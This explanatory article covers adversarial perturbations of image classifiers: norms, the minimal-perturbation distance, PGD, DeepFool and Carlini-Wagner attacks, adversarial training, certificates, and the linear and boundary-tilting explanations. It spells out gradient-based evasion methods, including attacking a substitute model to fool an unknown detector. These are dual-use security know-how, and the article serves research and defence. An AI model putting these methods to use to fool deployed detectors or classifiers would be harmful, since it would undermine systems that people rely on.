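# Whether small perturbations can always change a classifier's label, and what their size and content reveal

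## What counts as a small perturbation, and what is being asked

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "ship". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights on labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. In 2013 researchers discovered that they could make such a network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. A small change chosen to make the output wrong without changing a person's judgement of the picture is called an *adversarial perturbation*.

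RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to small perturbations, lists an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of its test pictures correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Two separate questions are whether every possible classifier must have some such weakness, and why the perturbations seldom resemble the class they produce. Both need some definitions first.

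### Regions and distances

The pictures in that test come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. This makes it a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. A classifier f gives a label to every point in the cube, nearly all of which look like television static. It therefore divides the cube into regions, one for each label, that meet at the *decision boundary*.

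A *perturbation* δ is whatever one adds to the picture x, value by value, to get the altered picture x + δ. The *minimal perturbation* is the shortest δ that changes the label, and its size is

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where ‖δ‖ stands for some measure of length. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call this quantity the robustness of the classifier at x. Geometrically it is the distance from x to the nearest region with a different label. (Strictly, the nearest boundary point may still carry the old label, so a search has to step slightly past it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply their final perturbation by 1.02 for this reason.)

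Some δ of this kind exists for every classifier that uses at least two labels, because δ can be y − x for any picture y with a different label. Adding this δ replaces x with y, so the change of label is unsurprising, as when a picture of a dog is replaced with a picture of a ship. The distance between two points in the CIFAR-10 cube is at most the length of its diagonal, √3,072 or about 55.4, so δ can't be larger than that.

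So the claim worth arguing about is that r(x) is smaller than any change that would alter a *person's* label for x. That claim can be false, and it is much harder to check, because nobody has a formula for where people would draw the boundaries in the cube.

### Measuring size

Researchers mostly get round this by substituting a *norm*, a numerical measure of the size of δ, and choosing a limit that looks safely small. Three are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ0 norm (not truly a norm, though everyone uses the word) counts how many values changed at all. If k values changed, then

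‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √k · ‖δ‖∞.

On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, about 3% of the full range. A change of exactly that size in all 3,072 values has ℓ2 length (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. For comparison, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the expected squared distance between two random points of the cube as 3,072/6 = 512, which puts them about 22.6 apart. The perturbation covers a thirteenth of that distance. (Random points are static, of course, and two photographs may well lie closer together.)

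Euclidean length alone is a poor measure of how visible a change is. Repainting one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 and has length √3, about 1.73, which is about the same as the faint change spread over the whole picture. Length also grows with the number of values. Networks commonly receive each photograph from ImageNet, a collection of larger pictures, as 150,528 values, and changing each value by only 4/255 gives a length of 6.1. To compare changes across collections, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of δ by the length of the picture.

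The choice of norm affects where a perturbation is noticeable. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after an ℓ∞ perturbation. This perturbation leaves visible mottling in the smooth sky, whereas a sparse perturbation, limited to a small subset of the pixels, blends into the grass.

None of these norms measures what a person sees, and they are clearly poor substitutes for human perception when large changes are allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label. The norms work better when the changes are small, and some researchers have checked this. *The Limitations of Deep Learning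 in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports that 349 online participants still recognised the great majority of altered handwritten digits.

Even perturbations within the 8/255 limit may change what people see in a picture. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their most resistant network got wrong under attack at that limit. They showed the altered versions to three human raters and to GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, and concluded that 727 were no longer recognisable as their original class. They estimate that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked test pictures correctly, assuming that people get right every picture the network got right. The three raters were members of the research team, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The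 attack also targeted a network trained to resist perturbations, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that perturbations made against such networks fool people more easily. For those networks, a test with a fixed norm limit can count a label change as an error even when a person would consider the change correct.

### Every classifier, every input, any label

"A small perturbation can always change the label" is several claims at once, and their truth varies a good deal.

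The claim could cover every possible classifier or only trained ones. Experiments on networks support only the narrower claim. The broader claim needs a proof, and the proofs rely on assumptions about the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function generates the pictures from a long list of random numbers. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the pictures of a class are not too densely concentrated in a small part of the cube.

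The claim may also cover every input, most inputs or some. The difference is easy to see in a toy classifier that labels a CIFAR-10-sized picture "bright" if its values average more than 0.5, and "dark" otherwise.

- *Some inputs.* The claim holds at any size one likes, and it holds for any classifier with two labels. The cube has no gaps, so the regions touch, and points close to the boundary need only a tiny push.
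- *Every input.* The claim fails. An entirely black picture lies 27.7 from the boundary in ℓ2 length, further than the typical distance between two random points.
- *Most inputs.* The answer depends on which inputs one has in mind. Among random points of the cube, about two in three lie within 0.29 of the boundary, because the average of 3,072 independent values is nearly always very close to 0.5. A photograph whose values average 0.4 lies 5.5 away.

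Small perturbations easily change a classifier's label for an image of static, but the same classifier's label for a dim photograph is fairly robust to them. Much of the theoretical argument is about which of these two cases real images resemble.

An *untargeted* perturbation may change the label to any other, while a *targeted* one must produce a label chosen in advance. With ten classes, every picture has nine targeted distances, and r(x) is the smallest of them. A small perturbation might be enough to change a network's label for a picture of a dog to "cat", while changing it to "ship" might take a much larger one.

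Fawzi and colleagues also distinguish perturbations that may produce any point in the cube from those that must produce a picture the data source could have generated. Researchers often suppose that natural pictures lie near a thin, lower-dimensional set inside the cube, called the *data manifold*. On that view, the restricted search must stay on this set. The smallest restricted perturbation that changes the label can never be smaller than the smallest unrestricted one. The definition of r(x) above is unrestricted, as are nearly all the measurements.

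### Searching for perturbations, and training against them

With 3,072 values to adjust, there are too many possible changes to try at random, so attackers use the *gradient*. A network's *loss* is a number that is large when its output is far from the correct label. For each value in the picture, an attacker can calculate how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly, and the gradient is the list of these rates. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture so that the loss rises.

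The standard attack is *projected gradient descent*. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss.) In the ℓ∞ version the attacker picks a limit ε and starts from a random point within ε of the original picture. Every value then moves by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 1, goes back to the nearest permitted value; this is the projection. The attacker recalculates the gradient and repeats:

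x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇L(x_t) ),

where L is the loss and Π the projection. A one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, is quicker and weaker.

This procedure searches for any perturbation within ε that changes the label, rather than the shortest one. DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, estimates r(x) more directly. It approximates the network as linear around the current point, which makes the boundary a flat surface, and moves to the nearest point on that surface. It then repeats the approximation and the move from the new point until the label changes.

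*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training procedure. For each batch of training pictures, the trainer first runs an attack against the network as it stands. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels, and moves on to the next batch, where the attack faces a slightly different network. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

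min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the trainer's.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training at 8/255, with seven attack steps per picture, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The best entry on RobustBench at this limit, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Robust networks also remain less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 82–94% for robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 99.44% for the best ordinary ones.

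### What a search can prove

The attacked figures above are the shares of test pictures that the network still labelled correctly after an attack. *Robust accuracy* proper is a stricter measure, the share of pictures that the network labels correctly at *every* point within the stated distance ε. For a correctly labelled picture, this means r(x) > ε.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on r(x), because it finds a perturbation that works. A failed attack proves nothing, since a better one might have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is also an upper estimate. The same network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, as the search improved. Estimates of r(x) also fall as the search improves. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average perturbation of 12% of the picture's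 length with the fast gradient sign method and 2.3% with DeepFool, though part of that gap comes from their using a single step size for all pictures in the first method. They acknowledge that DeepFool isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum either, so the true average could be lower still.

A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label of a given picture, so it gives a lower bound on r(x). At a perturbation size of 8/255, one network on RobustBench is proven robust on 32.24% of the test pictures and still labels 32.64% correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. An exact solver computes r(x) itself, where running one is feasible.

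### Noise, or something that means "cat"

The smallest change found that makes a network label a picture of a dog "cat" usually looks like speckle, though one would expect it to add something feline, perhaps by altering the ears. Salvatore and colleagues got a similar result starting from random static. They followed the gradient until a network gave one class a probability above 90%, and their examples of images confidently labelled "cat" still look like static to people.

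However, "meaningless" could mean either that a perturbation looks like noise to a person or that it carries no information about cats. The *semantic content* of a perturbation is the information it carries about the new class, and there are three ways to test for it.

In the viewing test, people look at the perturbation alone and report whether they recognise anything. A change of 8/255 must first be magnified about 16 times to fill the visible range. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people looked at adversarial noise by itself. The match between their brain responses and the network's internal responses weakened from the lower to the higher visual areas. This suggests that people do not recognise whatever structure the noise has for a network, but the evidence is indirect because the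 experiment measured similarity of response, not recognition.

The judgement test measures whether adding the perturbation to a picture moves people's answers towards the new class. More mistakes alone would not count, because any blemish can cause mistakes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) dealt with this by making people choose quickly between two labels that were both wrong. The perturbation shifted their choices towards the class it targeted, which a loss of picture quality alone would not do.

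In the learner test, which needs no human viewers, an experimenter trains a fresh classifier on perturbed pictures that carry their new labels, so a picture of a dog with a "cat" perturbation is labelled "cat". The experimenter then tests the classifier on ordinary photographs. If it recognises real cats, the perturbations must have carried information about cats. A perturbation could pass this test and fail the other two, which would mean that it holds real information about the class in a form that people do not use.

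## The 2013 experiments on image networks and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the first measurements of r(x) on deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected a network that classifies well to give the same label to very similar pictures, since a tiny change to a photograph doesn't normally change what it shows. To check, they chose a wrong label in advance and searched for the picture nearest to the original that the network gave that label.

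### How the search worked

For a picture x and a chosen label l, the problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖2 such that f(x + δ) = l and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The last condition keeps the result a valid picture. The label condition is awkward for a search, because it is all or nothing: until the label flips, it gives no hint about which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for the label l, which falls smoothly as the network's output shifts towards that label, and minimised

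c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l), with x + δ still inside the cube.

The number c is the price of length. When c is large, the cheapest solution leaves the picture almost untouched and the label stays as it was. When c is small, a longer δ becomes worth its cost and the label changes. Each c gives one candidate, so they searched along c for the value that just produced the label l. (Their text describes this as the minimum c that works. With the formula as they print it, the shortest successful perturbation belongs to the largest such c.)

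For each c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard method for minimising smooth functions of many variables. L-BFGS keeps the last few gradients and estimates from them how the slope is changing, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps than ordinary gradient descent, which uses only the current slope. "Box-constrained" means that it keeps every value between 0 and 1. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't, and later attacks found shorter perturbations.

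### What the search found

Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, and a network of about a billion weights trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They also attacked several small classifiers for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They report that, for every network and every picture, they could change the label with alterations that were hard to see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich", whatever the original showed.

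They measured size as *distortion*, which is ‖δ‖2/√n for a picture of n values, or roughly the typical change per value. For AlexNet the average over 64 pictures was 0.0065, less than two steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The digit classifiers needed larger changes:

| Digit classifier | Test error | Average distortion that made every label wrong | Error under random noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
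| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 11.3% |
| Linear, strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 4.3% |
| Linear classifier on learned features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 3.1% |

The networks with hidden layers make far fewer ordinary errors than the linear classifiers, yet they are about as easy to fool as the linear classifier with the weakest weight penalty, a term added to the training loss to discourage large weights. This is a first sign that depth isn't what makes the networks easy to fool.

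The contrast with random noise is much sharper. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is larger than the perturbations that made both two-layer networks misclassify every digit, but it caused no errors in either. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, yet the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly.

Bell repeated the attack a decade later in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024). For the network with two layers of 200 units, the mean distortion over 900 perturbed digits was 0.089, compared with 0.065 for Szegedy and colleagues. On ImageNet it was 0.0107 over 112 pictures, but Bell used VGG16, which is deeper than AlexNet, so the two ImageNet figures aren't strictly comparable. Bell reproduced the phenomenon without difficulty, though both averages were somewhat larger than the originals. The target labels,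 training and optimiser settings can all shift such an average.

### Perturbations that work on other networks

To test whether each perturbation depended on an accident of one network's training, Szegedy and colleagues fed the altered digits to networks that had played no part in the attack. Digits altered to fool the network with layers of 200 units also fooled the network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while those altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time.

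They then split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for a network from one half caused errors of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks from the other half, against 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of similar size. When they lengthened the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still gave under 3%. The direction seems to carry over better than the exact length, because a minimal perturbation stops just past the boundary of the network it was made for and can fall short of a slightly different boundary in another network.

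Computer security researchers independently developed the idea of attacking a trained classifier by following gradients, because they worried that someone might disguise a malicious input to evade a detector. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, applied gradient-based attacks to neural networks and to support vector machines, or SVMs, which separate two classes with the widest margin they can. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library, includes a digit example adapted from that work. The attack starts from a 3 and lowers the SVM's score for "3" step by step until the classifier labels the digit 7. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), from the same line of research, reports an early form of transfer, in which an attacker who doesn't know the target classifier can train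 a substitute on other data, attack the substitute, and reliably evade the target with the result.

### Rare errors near every input

Szegedy and colleagues offered a calculation and a conjecture to explain how a network that labels nearly all test pictures correctly could also mislabel a picture very close to each of them.

The calculation gives an upper limit on how much a network can enlarge a perturbation. A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and passes on another. Layer k has a *Lipschitz constant* L_k, the smallest number such that moving the layer's input by a distance ‖δ‖ never moves its output by more than L_k‖δ‖. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W_k and replaces negative results with zero. The replacement can't push two outputs further apart, so L_k is at most the largest factor by which W_k stretches any vector. Multiplying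 the constants of all the layers gives a limit L for the whole network.

For AlexNet the eight limits are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product is about 793,000. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by a score of 10. Overturning that lead requires moving the output by at least 10/√2, so the perturbation must be at least 10/(√2 × 793,000), or about 0.000009, long. This guarantee is almost useless, since the perturbations found for AlexNet were about 2.5 long (taking n as 150,528). Szegedy and colleagues note that a large limit doesn't prove that small perturbations exist. The worst stretching directions of successive layers need not line up. A small limit would guarantee that there are no such perturbations, so the researchers suggested penalising the limits during training.

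They conjectured that the wrongly labelled inputs are extremely rare, and so almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every test picture, just as rational numbers lie close to every real number. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns the analogy into an explicit classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, but every number tested has misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

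The comparison can't hold literally. A network's scores vary continuously with the input, so around any picture that it labels correctly by a clear margin, there is a small ball in which the label doesn't change. "Near" therefore has to mean close enough that people don't notice the difference. Tanay and Griffin also object that the conjecture doesn't explain why training should produce such a strange pattern. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the high non-linearity of deep networks, meaning their ability to bend and fold their decision boundaries.

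### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are fragile because they are too linear, which is almost the opposite of the earlier explanation.

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score w·x + b, multiplying each of the n values by its own weight and adding up, and the sign of the score decides the label. A perturbation δ moves the score by

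w·δ = w_1δ_1 + w_2δ_2 + … + w_nδ_n.

If no value may change by more than ε, each term is at most ε|w_i|. The attacker reaches this maximum in every term at once by raising each value whose weight is positive and lowering each value whose weight is negative. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), and it moves the score by

ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the signs are random instead, the terms mostly cancel, and the weighted sum typically moves by only ε‖w‖₂. The aimed perturbation moves it ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as far, although it changes no single value by more than the random one does. This factor equals √n when all the weights have the same size, which is about 388 for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. It is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve, and 1 if only one weight is nonzero.

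Neural networks aren't linear, but designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. If a network is close to linear around a picture, the gradient of its loss takes the place of w. The fast gradient sign method therefore adds ε·sign(∇L) to the picture in a single step. This should work poorly if the network is strongly curved, because the gradient would change along the way.

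On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. The deep network assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the full pixel range is plainly visible on a digit, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people still read the altered digits easily. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pictures, the error rate was 87.15%. For one ImageNet network, they show a changed label at ε = 0.007.

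Goodfellow and colleagues also varied the perturbation size ε along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the network's ten class scores. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This is direct evidence against the idea that errors lie in small, scattered pockets. It also partly explains why a perturbation made for one network can fool another. A perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with a network's gradient, and many directions satisfy both conditions for several networks at once.

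Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different classifiers make the same mistake. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near stored templates and is far from linear, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part, but not all, of transfer. A later explanation attributes transfer to features of the data that all the networks learn.

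Other remedies did little. An ensemble of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1%, and training on randomly perturbed digits left error rates of 86.2% or higher. Training on gradient-sign perturbations reduced the error rate on new ones from 89.4% to 17.9%, but only for this one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues add that such training can't make a linear classifier resistant, because its score can't stay constant around every training picture and still differ between classes.

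### Is high dimension enough?

The factor of √n compares the effect of an aimed perturbation with that of a random one, but the aimed one may still have to be large to change the label. The toy classifier that labels a picture "bright" if its values average more than 0.5 is linear with equal weights, so an aimed perturbation shifts the average about 55 times (√3,072) as much as random signs do. For a photograph whose values average 0.4, the best attack must still raise every value by 0.1. Anyone can see that change and would agree that the picture has become brighter.

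The smallest ε that can change the label is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁, which depends on both the weights and the score the attacker has to cancel. For random static, the values average out, so the score per value and the necessary ε both shrink like 1/√n as pictures grow. For the dim photograph, the average stays at 0.4 at any resolution, so the necessary ε stays at 0.1. The linear explanation therefore predicts that larger pictures need smaller perturbations only where real pictures behave like static with respect to the classifier's weights.

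Tanay and Griffin argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the picture grows, w·x grows in proportion to n just as w·δ does, so their ratio stays constant. They trained a linear SVM to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again with the digits enlarged to 200 × 200, which multiplies the dimension by 51. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation that fooled the classifier on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31. At both sizes, the root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.16 and the digits looked equally altered. But enlarging a digit mostly copies existing information, so the experiment doesn't cover image collections where extra pixels add new detail.

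They also built a set of pictures on which a linear classifier does not have this weakness. Each picture is 100 × 100 pixels, with random static on the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned weights near zero on the left and uniform weights on the right. Moving a picture with a black right half towards the boundary turns that half grey, and moving it the same distance again turns it white, so the perturbation produces a genuine member of the other class. A classifier can therefore be linear and have 10,000 input dimensions without having this weakness.

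High dimension isn't strictly necessary either, as an example with two coordinates shows. Let one class have first coordinate −1 and the other +1, while the second coordinate never strays more than 0.001 from zero. A classifier that goes by the sign of x_1 puts every point a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier that goes by the sign of x_1 + 100x_2 gives every point the same label as before, because 100 × 0.001 is too little to overturn a 1. Its boundary, however, passes about 0.01 from every point. (In two dimensions random changes would also cross it easily. Only in high dimension do the aimed and random cases come apart.)

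Tanay and Griffin call this *boundary tilting*. The boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data hardly vary, which barely reduces accuracy but brings the boundary close to every picture. They measure the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which labels each picture by the closer class average. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes 0.2% of the labels.

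On the 3s and 7s they varied how strongly the training penalised large weights. The angle was about 4° with the strongest penalty and about 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, and the strong tilt appeared as the classifier began to overfit. They suspect that deep networks are fragile for the same reason and that a suitable penalty might fix this, though they knew of none. Tilting explains how a linear classifier can be both accurate and fragile, but the transfer results make overfitting a less convincing explanation for deep networks. Two networks that overfit separate halves of the data would fit different accidental features, so there is no obvious reason for them to tilt the same way. Yet the lengthened perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues caused errors in networks trained on the other half up to 50% of the time.

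### Random directions and restricted attacks

The linear argument is better supported as an explanation of why random changes must be larger than aimed ones to change the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries. Suppose the boundary is flat near a picture x and lies at distance r(x) from it. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it. A random direction in d dimensions is mostly parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of each unit of movement goes towards it. A random change must therefore have a size of about √d · r(x) to reach the boundary.

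This explains the noise experiments on MNIST. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a total length of about 2.8, but it moves a digit by only about 0.1 along any one direction. The boundary of the smaller two-layer network was typically about 1.6 away (0.058 × 28).

If an attacker can use any combination of m random directions, the required length is about √(d/m) · r(x), provided that the boundary is not too curved. With 1% of the dimensions available, that is only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on two small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two large ones for ImageNet. With 1% to 100% of the dimensions available, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. They couldn't measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, but in two-dimensional slices the boundaries looked nearly flat,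 except where the regions of several classes meet.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured the success rate of projected gradient descent rather than the length of the shortest perturbation. They let the attack change only a random subset of the input values, in tests that included 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the success rate depended almost entirely on the product of ε and the fraction of values the attack could change. An attacker who controls a tenth of the values therefore needs ten times the ε for the same success rate. Under an ℓ2 limit, the success rate depended on the square root of that fraction, so the same attacker needs a perturbation about 3.2 times as long. Success fell sharply only when the attack could change less than about a tenth of the values.

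Both rules follow from the linear formula, since a random tenth of the values accounts on average for a tenth of ‖w‖₁ and a tenth of ‖w‖₂². The close fit is good evidence that networks are locally linear. Godfrey and colleagues also take it as support for the view that networks are fragile because they are locally linear in many dimensions. But the rules only convert the strength of an unrestricted attack into that of a restricted one. They don't determine how small r(x) is, and a robust classifier with a flat boundary would obey them too.

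### How a linear perturbation looks

For a linear classifier, the best perturbation reflects the weights. Under an ℓ2 limit it is proportional to the weight vector w, and under an ℓ∞ limit it is proportional to the signs of w's entries. Apart from its overall sign, it is the same for every input. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so the perturbation does too, but it still shows what the network responds to around each image.

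Whether the result resembles the new class therefore depends on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues looked at the sign pattern for a classifier of 3s and 7s and judged that people wouldn't recognise it as related to either digit. Tanay and Griffin looked at the weights of such classifiers and saw roughly the average 3 minus the average 7. The norm may explain part of the disagreement, since taking signs gives the faintest weight in an empty corner the same prominence as the strongest one on the stroke. When Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty on large weights, the weights came to look like random noise instead. The perturbations became fainter and harder to interpret, much like those of deep ImageNet networks, although the classifier was still linear.

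So linearity alone does not predict whether a perturbation will look like speckle or a recognisable digit. Speckle appears when the weights rely on fine patterns that vary little across the pictures. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on this by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along these low-variation directions, which would keep perturbations closer to the data manifold and make them easier to interpret.

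An attacker who accepts a perturbation larger than the minimum can also choose much of its appearance. In one search, Fawzi and colleagues used only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. They found a combination, too faint to see in the finished picture, that made a network classify the image as a pineapple, even though the words have nothing to do with pineapples. The combination only had to overlap enough with the network's gradient, whereas the minimal perturbation has to follow the gradient exactly, whatever it looks like.

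## Measuring the smallest perturbation of a digit classifier

For a linear classifier, one division gives the distance r(x) from an input x to the decision boundary. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers bound r(x) from above with attacks and from below with certificates, or compute it with an exact solver if the network is small enough. They have done all three for networks that classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, so it is possible to check how much the attacks overestimate r(x).

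### Stepping to the boundary

Suppose that the sign of a score f(x) decides the label. Near x the score is roughly linear,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

and the boundary lies where this equals zero, so δ has to satisfy ∇f(x)·δ = −f(x). The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Therefore

‖δ‖2 ≥ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖2,

and the shortest δ, which reaches this limit, points straight along the gradient: δ = −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖2². DeepFool takes this step, recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats. For the ℓ∞ norm the same argument puts ‖∇f(x)‖₁ in the denominator, and every value moves by the same amount.

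A toy classifier with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Its only hidden unit is a *ReLU*, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − 1.

At the point (0.2, 0.2) the score is −0.6 and the gradient is (1, 1), which has length √2. DeepFool's first step, (0.3, 0.3), lands exactly on the boundary x_1 + x_2 = 1. The minimal perturbation has size 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42 in ℓ2 and 0.6/2 = 0.3 in ℓ∞.

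A digit classifier produces ten scores, one for each digit, so DeepFool compares the current label's score with each of the other nine. For each comparison, it divides the difference between the scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the label with the smallest result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough to change the label.

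The DeepFool paper compares three ways of finding perturbations on two MNIST networks. For a small convolutional network (one that applies the same filters all over the picture), DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the picture's length as a vector of pixel values. The search of Szegedy and colleagues gave 25%, and the one-step fast gradient sign method gave 100%. For a fully connected network, DeepFool gave 11%, the older search 12%, and the fast gradient sign method 39%. DeepFool needed at most about a tenth of a second per digit, while the older search took seconds.

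### Trading length against the label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the slower kind of search, which minimises length and a label term together, and changed the label term. Szegedy and colleagues had used the training loss. Carlini and Wagner tried seven alternatives and settled on one that uses the network's *logits*, the raw class scores Z_i that the network computes before it converts them to probabilities. For a target label t they minimise

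‖δ‖2² + c · max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), 0 ).

The second term is how far the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class. It stays at zero once the target's score is the highest, so from then on only the perturbation's length matters. Here c multiplies this term, so the smallest c that still produces the target label tends to give the shortest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner look for that c by binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value. They also write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjust w instead of the pixel, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

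The training loss does worse because it is nearly flat around a confidently classified digit. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture but about 1/2 at the nearest adversarial one. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large near the boundary, where changing the label then outweighs keeping the perturbation small.

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 test digits on a network with 99.5% accuracy. When they targeted the easiest of the nine wrong labels for each digit, the average ℓ2 length was 1.36, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, whose estimate of r(x) had been about 55% too large. A randomly chosen target needed 1.76 on average, and the hardest needed 2.60. In ℓ∞ the three averages were 0.13, 0.16 and 0.23. Most altered digits looked unchanged, though turning one 7 into a 6 left visible marks.

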